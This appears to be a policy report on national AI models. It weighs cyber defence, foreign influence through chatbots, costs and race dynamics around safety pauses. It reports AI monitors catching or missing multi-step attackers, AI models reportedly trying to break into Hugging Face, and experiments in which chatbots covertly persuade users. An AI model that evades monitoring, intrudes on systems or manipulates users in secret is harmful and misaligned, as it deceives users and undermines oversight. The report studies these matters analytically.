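In an attack with 32 steps, as in "The Last Ones", a monitor that spots only 5% of actions still catches the attacker 81% of the time. An attacker with a newer model may be harder to spot. If the chance of being spotted at each step is halved, the monitor catches the attacker only 56% of the time. The real chances also depend on how similar the steps are, since a monitor that misses one kind of action will probably miss it again.

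Speed also matters because, given Astra's fastest time, waiting until Monday morning to respond to an alert could be too late. An older model can run overnight and disconnect a suspicious machine in seconds, if its owners have authorised it to.

One real case supports using weaker models in this way. In July 2026 OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. One success does not show how often such a defence would work.

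### Mistral's model for security teams

Mistral pitched Large 4, released in October, partly to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral gives the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index as 51%. The index tests whether a model can find flaws, reproduce them and repair them without breaking anything else, so it is closer to a defender's work than AISI's simulated attacks are.

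Large 4, which Mistral trained partly for defensive work, beats Kimi K3 by ten points on this index. A developer with a weaker general model may therefore compete in a chosen speciality. But Mistral's own chart appears to put two Chinese open models ahead of Large 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The chart includes no closed models, so it doesn't show how far Large 4 trails the frontier.

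LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judges that outside tests support Mistral's claims about security better than its claims about programming. It also reports that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, plans to test the model thoroughly. Mistral quotes the American consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 detected flaws in source code as often as other frontier cyber models. This result is encouraging, but Mistral chose the quotation, and a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

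In Mistral's tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. AISI warns that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove such refusals easily. Publishing the weights lets a French hospital keep its defences running during a cut-off, but it also gives attackers the same model.

### One flaw under different lags

This hypothetical example concerns a flaw in a patient-records program that only one country uses. In month 0, a frontier model becomes able to find the flaw, and the model's owner offers it to selected defenders. The public gets a comparable model in month 2, as with Mythos and Fable, and anyone can download one in month 5, which is within AISI's estimate. Judging and fixing the flaw takes one month, and installing the fix takes two. The figures in the table are months.

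| | Early access | Model 3 months behind | Downloaded model, 5 months behind | Model 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw | 0 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Fix is ready | 1 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Hospitals have installed it | 3 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Time exposed to attackers with a downloaded model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Time exposed to attackers who get round a public model's safeguards | 1 | 4 | 6 | 19 |

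The hospitals are exposed for one to four months with a three-month lag, and for well over a year with an 18-month lag. A hospital that downloads the same model as the attackers cuts its exposure by 13 months, so a government that has only an 18-month-old national model should not limit its security teams to it.

The result changes if the flaw is in a browser that the whole world uses. A company with early access finds it in month 0 and publishes a fix in month 1. Every hospital can be safe by month 3, whichever model it has. The published fix also shows attackers where to look, so the dangerous period is the two months that hospitals take to install it. A hospital can halve that period by using an older model to install updates in one month instead of two.

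### Pitting old defenders against new attackers

AISI plans to build test networks with active monitoring and real-time response. It could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a network like Zero Energy while models 3, 9, 18 and 24 months behind monitor it and respond, with the same human staff on call. If the 18-month-old model stopped nearly as many attacks as the newest one, a trailing model would be good enough for monitoring and response.

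A second trial would cover repair. Researchers would collect several hundred recently discovered flaws that no model had seen in training and restore the faulty versions of the software. Teams would have three months to find and fix as many flaws as they could. One team would have the newest model and the usual staff, and another would have an 18-month-old model and twice as many people to check and install fixes. If the second team left fewer dangerous flaws open, governments should spend on repair staff before spending on better models. The trial should include some obscure local programs, since a newer model's advantage is probably greatest in software that nobody has searched for flaws before.

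## Domestic language models and foreign influence over public information

A person who asks a foreign chatbot about a border dispute usually can't tell whether the answer is slanted or where the slant came from, whereas cyber defenders can often detect a break-in from their logs. A domestic model deals with some sources of slant much better than others.

| Route of influence | How it works | Whether a domestic model removes it |
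|---|---|---|
| Slant learned in training | The developer's texts and choices favour some people and ideas | Partly, since developers everywhere train on much of the same web text |
| Censorship | The developer's home government makes it withhold or distort answers | Yes, if the developer trains from scratch, but its own government may censor too |
| Planted propaganda | A state fills the web with articles that models learn from or find in searches | No, unless the developer filters them out |
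| Deliberate persuasion | A supplier, or a campaign using its model, argues for a position | Only for people who use the domestic model, and only against the supplier |

### Slant by country and by language

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared models' political judgements indirectly. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was.

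The ratings varied with the developer's home region. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models working in Chinese mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language had a separate effect, and models asked in Russian gave answers more critical of the West. Ratings also differed among models from the same country. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than other American models did, and xAI's Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty.

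Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was one of the most distinctive models. It has only seven billion parameters, so a developer far behind the frontier can still give a model its own outlook. Buyl and colleagues did not investigate which design choices produced the differences.

Other researchers have found that most models give similar answers to political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models fell into the same libertarian-left quarter of a political test. Both findings can be true, because two models may give similar answers about welfare spending and different answers about Taiwan. A government worried about foreign influence should care more about questions in which a foreign state has an interest, such as those about Taiwan. General political tests largely leave these out.

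### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. A version of ChatGLM released before the rules refused 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one that described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

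The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain most of it. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

People outside China may see less party messaging from Chinese models. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports a test that asked about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the party's messages in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four. A Spanish user might therefore get a straight answer about Tiananmen but a slanted one about protests in Madrid. There is less official evidence on newer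 models because, according to a letter from the American congressman Khanna (2026), CAISI has stopped publishing such results.

A model trained from scratch at home avoids Beijing's rules, but many national projects adapt the weights of foreign models. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls information guidance, the steering of opinion by choosing what to tell people. Versions of DeepSeek that no longer refused questions still gave answers steered in this way.

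Distillation may remove more of the slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship did not carry over. CTGT sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models, and it tested only one pair. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so its training examples may have contained less politics. Until someone explains the difference, a government that adapts a Chinese model should test the result in its own language, on its own disputes as well as China's.

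### State media in the training text

A government can influence models it doesn't regulate if it controls enough of the text they learn from. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

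Waight and colleagues then trained an open model, Llama 2, on more of this material. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time.

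Small languages may be more exposed to propaganda because they have less other text to dilute it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Chatbots that search the web also cite state media. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people ask in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's news outlets go to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they ask in English.

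### The dispute over the Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network seems to be a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots. Its roughly 150 websites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, though its sites have few human readers.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported the results of testing ten chatbots on 15 false stories. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. The Decoder reported that one of the ten was Mistral's Le Chat, so NewsGuard did not assume that a European chatbot would be immune.

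A later study in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found much less disinformation than NewsGuard did. It tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, run from Manchester and Bern. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, points out that the study published its method in detail and NewsGuard did not, but argues that the two results are compatible. Chatbots drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a question had received little coverage elsewhere. NewsGuard took its test stories from the network, so its questions were probably more likely to be on such thinly covered topics.

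The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary questions about Ukraine. The higher one may be closer for questions about an invented small-town Latvian scandal that no reliable newspaper has written about. A domestic chatbot that searches the same web will find the same fake articles.

A domestic developer can at least clean its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, excluded Russian state propaganda, partly by using a list of sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They believe they were the first to do this. A large American company could do the same but has less reason to study Latvian disputes closely.

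A government might protect more people by paying to make reliable reporting in its language freely available to AI developers, which could improve the answers of foreign models as well as its own. Waight and colleagues note that state media are often free to read, while good newspapers restrict access to their work.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily use

AI can argue very well when people agree to listen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world-champion debaters, who could win up to £1,000. AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

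The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the quantity of information it offers. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A foreign power that wanted a lasting change of opinion would have to keep the conversations going.

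Anyone using a chatbot for foreign influence would also have to get people to start persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points in a group that used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Chatbots can't force users into that kind of conversation, so the researchers think survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies.

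Evidence from real campaigns supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI has shown no sign there of the persuasive power it has in studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use it.

Covert influence may still work better when people have no firm view on a subject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an online shopping experiment in which 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when a chatbot was free to promote it, and only 17.9% noticed the persuasion. When the chatbot hid its intent, 9.5% noticed. People asking about an unfamiliar foreign war may be more like these shoppers than like people arguing about taxes.

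A domestic model offers no protection against a foreign campaign that contacts citizens through messaging apps, because the people running the campaign use their own model. It is more useful against bias from a foreign supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If American models would not argue for a tax on American technology companies, the tax's supporters could use a domestic one. An older model would probably be good enough, since much of a model's advantage in persuasion comes from writing many claims quickly.

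### Why language and use matter more than raw ability

Stronger models are not necessarily less slanted. In tests by Waight and colleagues, an AI judge found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. The figure also rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Once a model can explain a pension reform in good Estonian, further capability adds little for the person asking. Knowledge of Estonian politics and careful selection of Estonian sources probably matter more than 18 months of general progress.

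But a domestic chatbot benefits only the people who use it. The National reports, without giving a source, that between 70 and 80% of Europeans use American AI models. Reliable user numbers for national chatbots are much harder to find. Colville and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of 292 European AI users were willing to use Chinese models, so national origin may not attract many users by itself.

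The share of users limits the protection. Suppose every foreign chatbot in a country secretly pushed the same policy, and each user's opinion moved as much as in the eight-week experiment. In a country with N adults, the number of people who changed their minds would be

N × u × e,

where u is the share of adults who use those chatbots and e is the effect, here 0.01. With 40 million adults and a share of 75%, that is 300,000 people. If a domestic model won over a tenth of those users, the number would fall to 270,000, and if it won half, to 150,000. The example is extreme, because rival American companies are unlikely to push one policy together, but any protection through use would shrink in the same way.

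A model's general ability matters indirectly, because many people will ask about an election in the same app that helps them with homework or programming, and they will choose the app that does those things best. A government has more influence where it picks the chatbot, such as in schools, libraries and public services, though pupils can still open another app on their phones.

### The home government's slant

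A domestic model that protects people from foreign governments' influence can leave them more exposed to their own government's. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found that censorship mainly affects a developer's domestic audience. A citizen asking about a minister's corruption may get a franker answer from a foreign model than from one the minister's government funds.

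Colville and colleagues report that developers in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote restricted definitions of rights. A national model can also acquire a slant from its training text without a government order. In a study of 37 countries with a language largely their own, Waight and colleagues found that in countries with a less free press, commercial models described governments more favourably in the local language relative to English. A national developer that relied more heavily on local-language text from these countries could make the slant worse.

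The danger is smaller in a country with a free press, but a later government may inherit the model. An independent body like a public broadcaster could run it and publish its data sources and instructions, so outsiders could notice changes. Buyl and colleagues want regulators to prevent one or a few models from dominating. By that standard, a national chatbot is useful alongside foreign ones but dangerous if it replaces them.

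### Evidence that would show protection

The cheapest test would be to ask the domestic chatbot and the most popular foreign ones several hundred questions in the local language, with web search switched on. The questions would cover disputes with foreign governments, invented stories from websites set up to spread them, and scandals involving the country's own leaders. Judges from different political parties would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A domestic model that did better on foreign disputes but worse on domestic scandals would have replaced a foreign slant with a domestic one.

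Showing an effect on people would take a much larger study. Researchers could give volunteers free use of either a domestic or a foreign chatbot for six months, then compare what they knew and believed about those subjects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about

15.7 / d²

people in each group. The stealth chatbot's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, so detecting a difference that small would take about 13,600 people per group, or fewer if the researchers also measured opinions beforehand.

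The study should let volunteers keep using other chatbots and record how often they do. If most people in the domestic group went back to ChatGPT within a few weeks, the domestic model would protect few of them, however good its answers were.

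## What the same money would buy in computing power, access and adoption

A domestic chatbot that few people use costs nearly as much to develop as a popular one. The cost also recurs, because a country that wants to stay a year behind the frontier needs a new model about every year.

### What it costs to keep up at a distance

Developers usually quote the cost of the final training run, which is a small part of what they spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest goes on trial runs, synthetic training data and models that are never released. A government should therefore multiply a quoted training cost by between four and ten to estimate the full computing cost.

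Training Mistral's Large 4 cost about $24 million in computing at $3 per chip-hour, if all 4,000 chips ran for the full period of roughly twelve weeks. If Denain and Wu's ratios apply, the research behind it would have cost $100 million to $250 million in computing alone.

Salaries and data are extra costs. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $312 million, of which 59% went on research computing and 23% on staff, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, it spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development, up 34%, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). That is about €530 million a year. Z.ai stays closer to the frontier than most national programmes are meant to, so this is probably more than they need. But Western researchers cost more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000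 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Motif shows how low the cost can go. Its computing power cost about $15 million. Adding 100 staff at $300,000 each and the $45 million that South Korea spent on data for the first round of its competition brings the total to $90 million, or roughly €80 million, a year. However, Motif was one of several Korean teams, and a government that picks a worse team would spend the same amount on a weaker model.

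The leading AI companies spend far more. Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Sacra puts the company's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, over four times as much as in the same months of 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing this year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These sums include the cost of serving customers.

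If the leaders keep raising their research budgets, a follower with a fixed lag may have to raise its own too, because it repeats their work a year or two later at a discount. If the first year costs c and the cost is multiplied by g each year, n years cost

c(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1).

| Yearly growth in cost | Lean laboratory, five years | Close follower, five years | When €5 billion runs out for the close follower |
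|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0.4 billion | €2.7 billion | In year ten |
| 34%, as at Z.ai | €0.8 billion | €5.2 billion | Late in year five |
| Doubling | €2.5 billion | €16 billion | Early in year four |
| Tripling, like OpenAI's computing budget | €9.7 billion | €64 billion | Midway through year three |

Z.ai has kept up reasonably well with growth of about a third, so the last two rows may be too pessimistic. They still show why a government should not promise to stay a fixed time behind the frontier on a flat budget.

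### Three uses for €5 billion

A government with €5 billion to spend over five years could, on Z.ai's figures, keep a national model close behind the leading Chinese ones with yearly updates, but it would have no money left for the chips needed to run the model for users.

The same €5 billion could go into data centres that can run any model. Mensah (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. If the loan covers the whole cost, that is about €52,000 per chip. Each chip's share of the power is 3.2 kilowatts, so electricity for five years at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour adds €14,000. With another €10,000 per chip for staff and repairs, €5 billion would be enough to buy about 66,000 chips and run them for five years.

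That would be enough to keep AI agents working for a million essential staff during a cut-off, even if the operator were much less efficient than DeepSeek. But prices vary widely. South Korea plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 chips, or about $290,000 each, perhaps because the budget includes newer chips and running costs. At that price, €5 billion would buy only 20,000 chips.

The third use is access and training. A subscription to a good assistant costs perhaps €25 a month. Five years of that plus €500 of training comes to €2,000 per person, so the money would cover 2.5 million workers and officials. With subscriptions for heavy use of agents, at an assumed €200 a month, it would cover only 400,000.

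| Danger | National model | Data centres | Subscriptions and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of supply | Helps if the country has chips to run it | Help, with a downloaded model | Add to the loss, though trained staff adapt faster |
| Bad terms | Helps if it is the best fallback | Help, since they make switching easier | May win a bulk discount but deepen dependence |
| Cyberattack | Helps with monitoring and installing fixes | Can run newer downloaded models | Help most, while access lasts |
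| Foreign influence | Helps those who use it | No help without a suitable model | No help |
| Domination | Little help | Little help | Little help, beyond a stronger economy |

The data centres protect against the first two dangers better than the model does, as long as good open-weight models remain available. Only the model gives much protection against foreign influence, and a lean laboratory would be enough to provide it.

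### What adoption has returned so far

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. Customer support suits AI unusually well because the same problems come up repeatedly.

Results from office work are weaker. The UK government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they said it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their time. But the Department for Business and Trade found no solid evidence in its own trial that the time saved had made staff more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Users saved about 3% of their working hours,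 and the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours worked.

Whether subscriptions pay therefore depends on what people do with the time, and on how many would have used AI anyway. For each worker the government covers, the yearly gain is

e × W × s × r,

where e is the share of workers who start using AI because of the programme, W is what a worker costs per year, s is the share of time that users save, and r is the share of that time that turns into useful work. In the Danish survey, 47% of workers used AI chatbots when their employer did not encourage it and 83% when it did, which suggests an e of 0.36. That may be too high, since keen employers may hire keen workers. With W at €50,000 and s at 3%, the gain is €540 × r.

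Subscriptions and training together cost €400 a year per worker, so they pay for themselves only if about three-quarters of the saved time becomes useful work. Training alone costs €100, and pays for itself once a fifth of the saved time becomes useful work, if it persuades as many people to use whatever assistant they can already get as the two together would. Governments should probably be wary of buying subscriptions for companies that would have bought their own. The National reported that von der Leyen told French employers that European businesses already adopt AI about as fast as American ones.

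All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can do much more, so the gains from adoption today should be larger. But a national model two years behind the frontier in December 2026 is about as good as the best models in these studies, so it could deliver similar gains if people used it. The evidence supports spending on adoption more clearly than spending on the frontier.

### What public computing programmes have delivered

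The EU's largest plan is for up to seven AI gigafactories, backed by €10 billion of public money. The EU would provide half of this, with up to €500 million each for four projects and up to €1 billion each for three larger ones, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Member states are to provide at least as much.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed only €1 billion of this money, and that the other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027. The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, not to pay for construction. It will spend up to the equivalent of 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and member states will at least match that. Private investors have to finance each site, at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, before they receive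 any of this money.

On these terms, €5 billion could support nearly €15 billion of equipment, but the public would get only its share of the computing time. Foreign cloud companies may be anchor customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. If foreign access were cut off, a government could not count on the capacity allotted to those companies.

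Bidding has been slow. The call was due to close on 12 November, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. In October the EU moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported. The lack of bids alone proves little, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. But two weeks after that extension, the deadline for one of the two lots moved again, to 4 February 2027, because some member states had not finished their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The EU wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026).

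Smaller programmes have moved faster. The EU's supercomputing body is setting up 19 "AI factories", which give small companies free support, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). Six of them together cost about €485 million, based on figures in ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites*. India's government says it has made 38,000 chips available to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In South Korea, developers have already used the state's chips to build several published models. None of these programmes has shown how much its users would have achieved by renting chips commercially.

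### Models that governments and companies gave up

Singapore kept its programme but changed how it builds its models. It trained the first version of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, from scratch in 2023. Later versions started from foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The team kept its data and language expertise but stopped paying to develop general abilities it could get for free.

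Germany's Aleph Alpha, once the country's main hope for a rival to OpenAI, stopped competing on large models in 2024 and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon also started respectably but fell well behind the frontier. These cases don't show that every national model will fail, but a government should ask what it would still have if it stopped spending after two years. Data centres would still run other developers' models and trained staff would keep some of their skills, but an old model would be worth little.

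### The builders' replies

Supporters of national models answer that a laboratory leaves behind people who know how to build the next one. Chatham House says Google's purchase of DeepMind led a steady stream of British AI researchers to move to the United States, and thinks a single frontier laboratory founded in Britain could transform the country's prospects. This is a fair point, but a lean laboratory can also keep a skilled team together. Chatham House also warns that too much emphasis on AI research can hinder its adoption.

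They also argue that building keeps money at home. A national laboratory would keep more at home than subscriptions, since three-quarters of the subscription cost in the example goes to a foreign supplier. But if a laboratory divides its budget as Z.ai did, staff receive less than a quarter of it, and much of the computing bill goes to Nvidia. Owning shares may bring more back, because a government can sell them later if they hold their value, which it can't do with expired subscriptions. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's €3 billion fundraising, and the company's valuation had nearly doubled in a year, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

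The best reply from supporters of a national model is that a country can't buy access once the seller withholds it. The model would then be a form of insurance, and its value depends on how likely a long cut-off is and what the country could use instead. Suppose 2.5 million workers each gain €1,500 a year from AI, or 3% of the cost of employing them, and a national model would preserve 87% of that gain during a cut-off. The table shows the annual probability of a year-long cut-off at which the national model would pay for itself.

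| What the country could use without a national model | Lean laboratory, €80 million a year | Close follower, €530 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 16% |
| An ageing download that preserves 60% of the gain | 8% | 52% |
| A recent download that preserves 80% | 30% | Never |

The figures leave out hospitals, defence and the chips that any fallback needs. Including essential services would strengthen the case for having a fallback, but not necessarily for building one. A lean laboratory looks like reasonable insurance if developers may stop releasing open models. The close follower is hard to justify as insurance unless a long cut-off is likely.

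### Whether pooling changes the sums

Several countries can share the cost of developing a model, because that cost hardly depends on how many people use the model. Five countries that split a €530 million programme would pay €106 million each, not much more than one lean laboratory costs. Sharing saves much less on the computing needed to serve users.

A shared model is also safer than a shared data centre, because every partner can keep a complete copy of the weights. A data centre is in one country, whose government might put its own hospitals first in a crisis. Partners could therefore develop the model together and run it on their own chips, with a backup site abroad.

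Pooling has its own drawbacks. Eighteen countries have agreed to buy gigafactory computing time together, but the timetable has already slipped while some settle their budgets. The partners would also have to agree on where to put the laboratory and which languages to favour. Pooling on this scale would still not be enough to reach the frontier. The EU hopes for about €30 billion of investment in all seven gigafactories over several years, which is less than OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026.

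### How to find out which use pays

A government could randomly assign several hundred comparable offices to four groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would get only training, the third would get training and a national or downloaded model, and the fourth would get training and the best American model. After a year, researchers would compare cases completed, errors and full cost. If training alone produced most of the gain, the government should spend less on models of any kind. If the American model did far better than the national or downloaded one, that would be good evidence for the access view's main claim.

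For data centres, the useful figures are the share of public computing time that people use and its cost compared with renting the same chips commercially. A half-used gigafactory in 2029 would suggest that Europe had built ahead of its needs, although some spare capacity would be valuable if foreign providers cut off access.

National laboratories should publish their full yearly cost, including failed runs and salaries, alongside how far their best model lags behind the frontier. After three releases, it would be fairly clear whether a laboratory was holding its position and how fast the cost of doing so was rising.

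## Whether followers leave the leading developer less room to pause for safety

Governments that fund national models are also adding rivals, which may make the leading developers less willing to pause for safety. This drawback would not appear in any country's budget. A developer that is far enough ahead can stop making its models more capable for a while and still be ahead when it starts again. It might use the time to secure its weights against theft or to improve alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend). If a rival is close behind, the developer could lose its lead during even a short pause.

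### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

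Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as letting the leader win is worth at least as much, so the most safety the leader can afford is

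s = Δ / e, capped at 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the lead grows to 0.5, it can choose full safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with the highest enmity in the model (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
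| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowing how capable teams are adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts them too. More teams usually add to the danger as well, except when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

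The table counts against national models less than it seems to, because it assumes that every team draws its capability from the same range. Under that assumption, a new team adds risk because it may turn out to be first or second. The average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which in the table's example falls by half when the number of teams rises from two to five. A team that everyone knows to be third doesn't change Δ, so it doesn't change the leader's safety either. National models are close to this case, because the leaders can see from public tests roughly where Mistral stands.

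The model also gives all teams the same enmity. In the formula for the leader's safety, e is how much the second team minds losing to the leader, so a friendly country would limit the leader less than a hostile one equally far behind. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A trailing AI model with poor safeguards could do harm by itself, but that is a separate objection to having one.

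### The nearest rival sets the limit

Suppose the leader stops completely while one rival is 5 months behind and another is 18. If both rivals continue at the frontier's usual pace, the nearer one will catch up in 5 months. The leader would have the same 5 months if the other project shut down or halved its lag to 9 months.

Slowing down gives the leader no more room than stopping. At half its usual pace, it would stay ahead of the nearer rival for 10 months, compared with 5 if it stopped, but either way it would give up 5 months of progress.

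The more distant follower matters if the nearer rival joins the pause and the pause lasts longer than 18 months. It could matter sooner if the leader's pause lets it catch up faster than usual. A follower that makes v months of progress each month during the pause closes a lag of L months in L/v months.

| What happens while the leader stops | Leader's room (months) | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
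| Both rivals continue at the usual pace | 5 | The nearer rival |
| The nearer rival pauses too | 18 | The follower |
| The nearer rival pauses too, and the follower doubles its pace | 9 | The follower |
| The nearer rival continues, and the follower moves at four times the usual pace | 4.5 | The follower |

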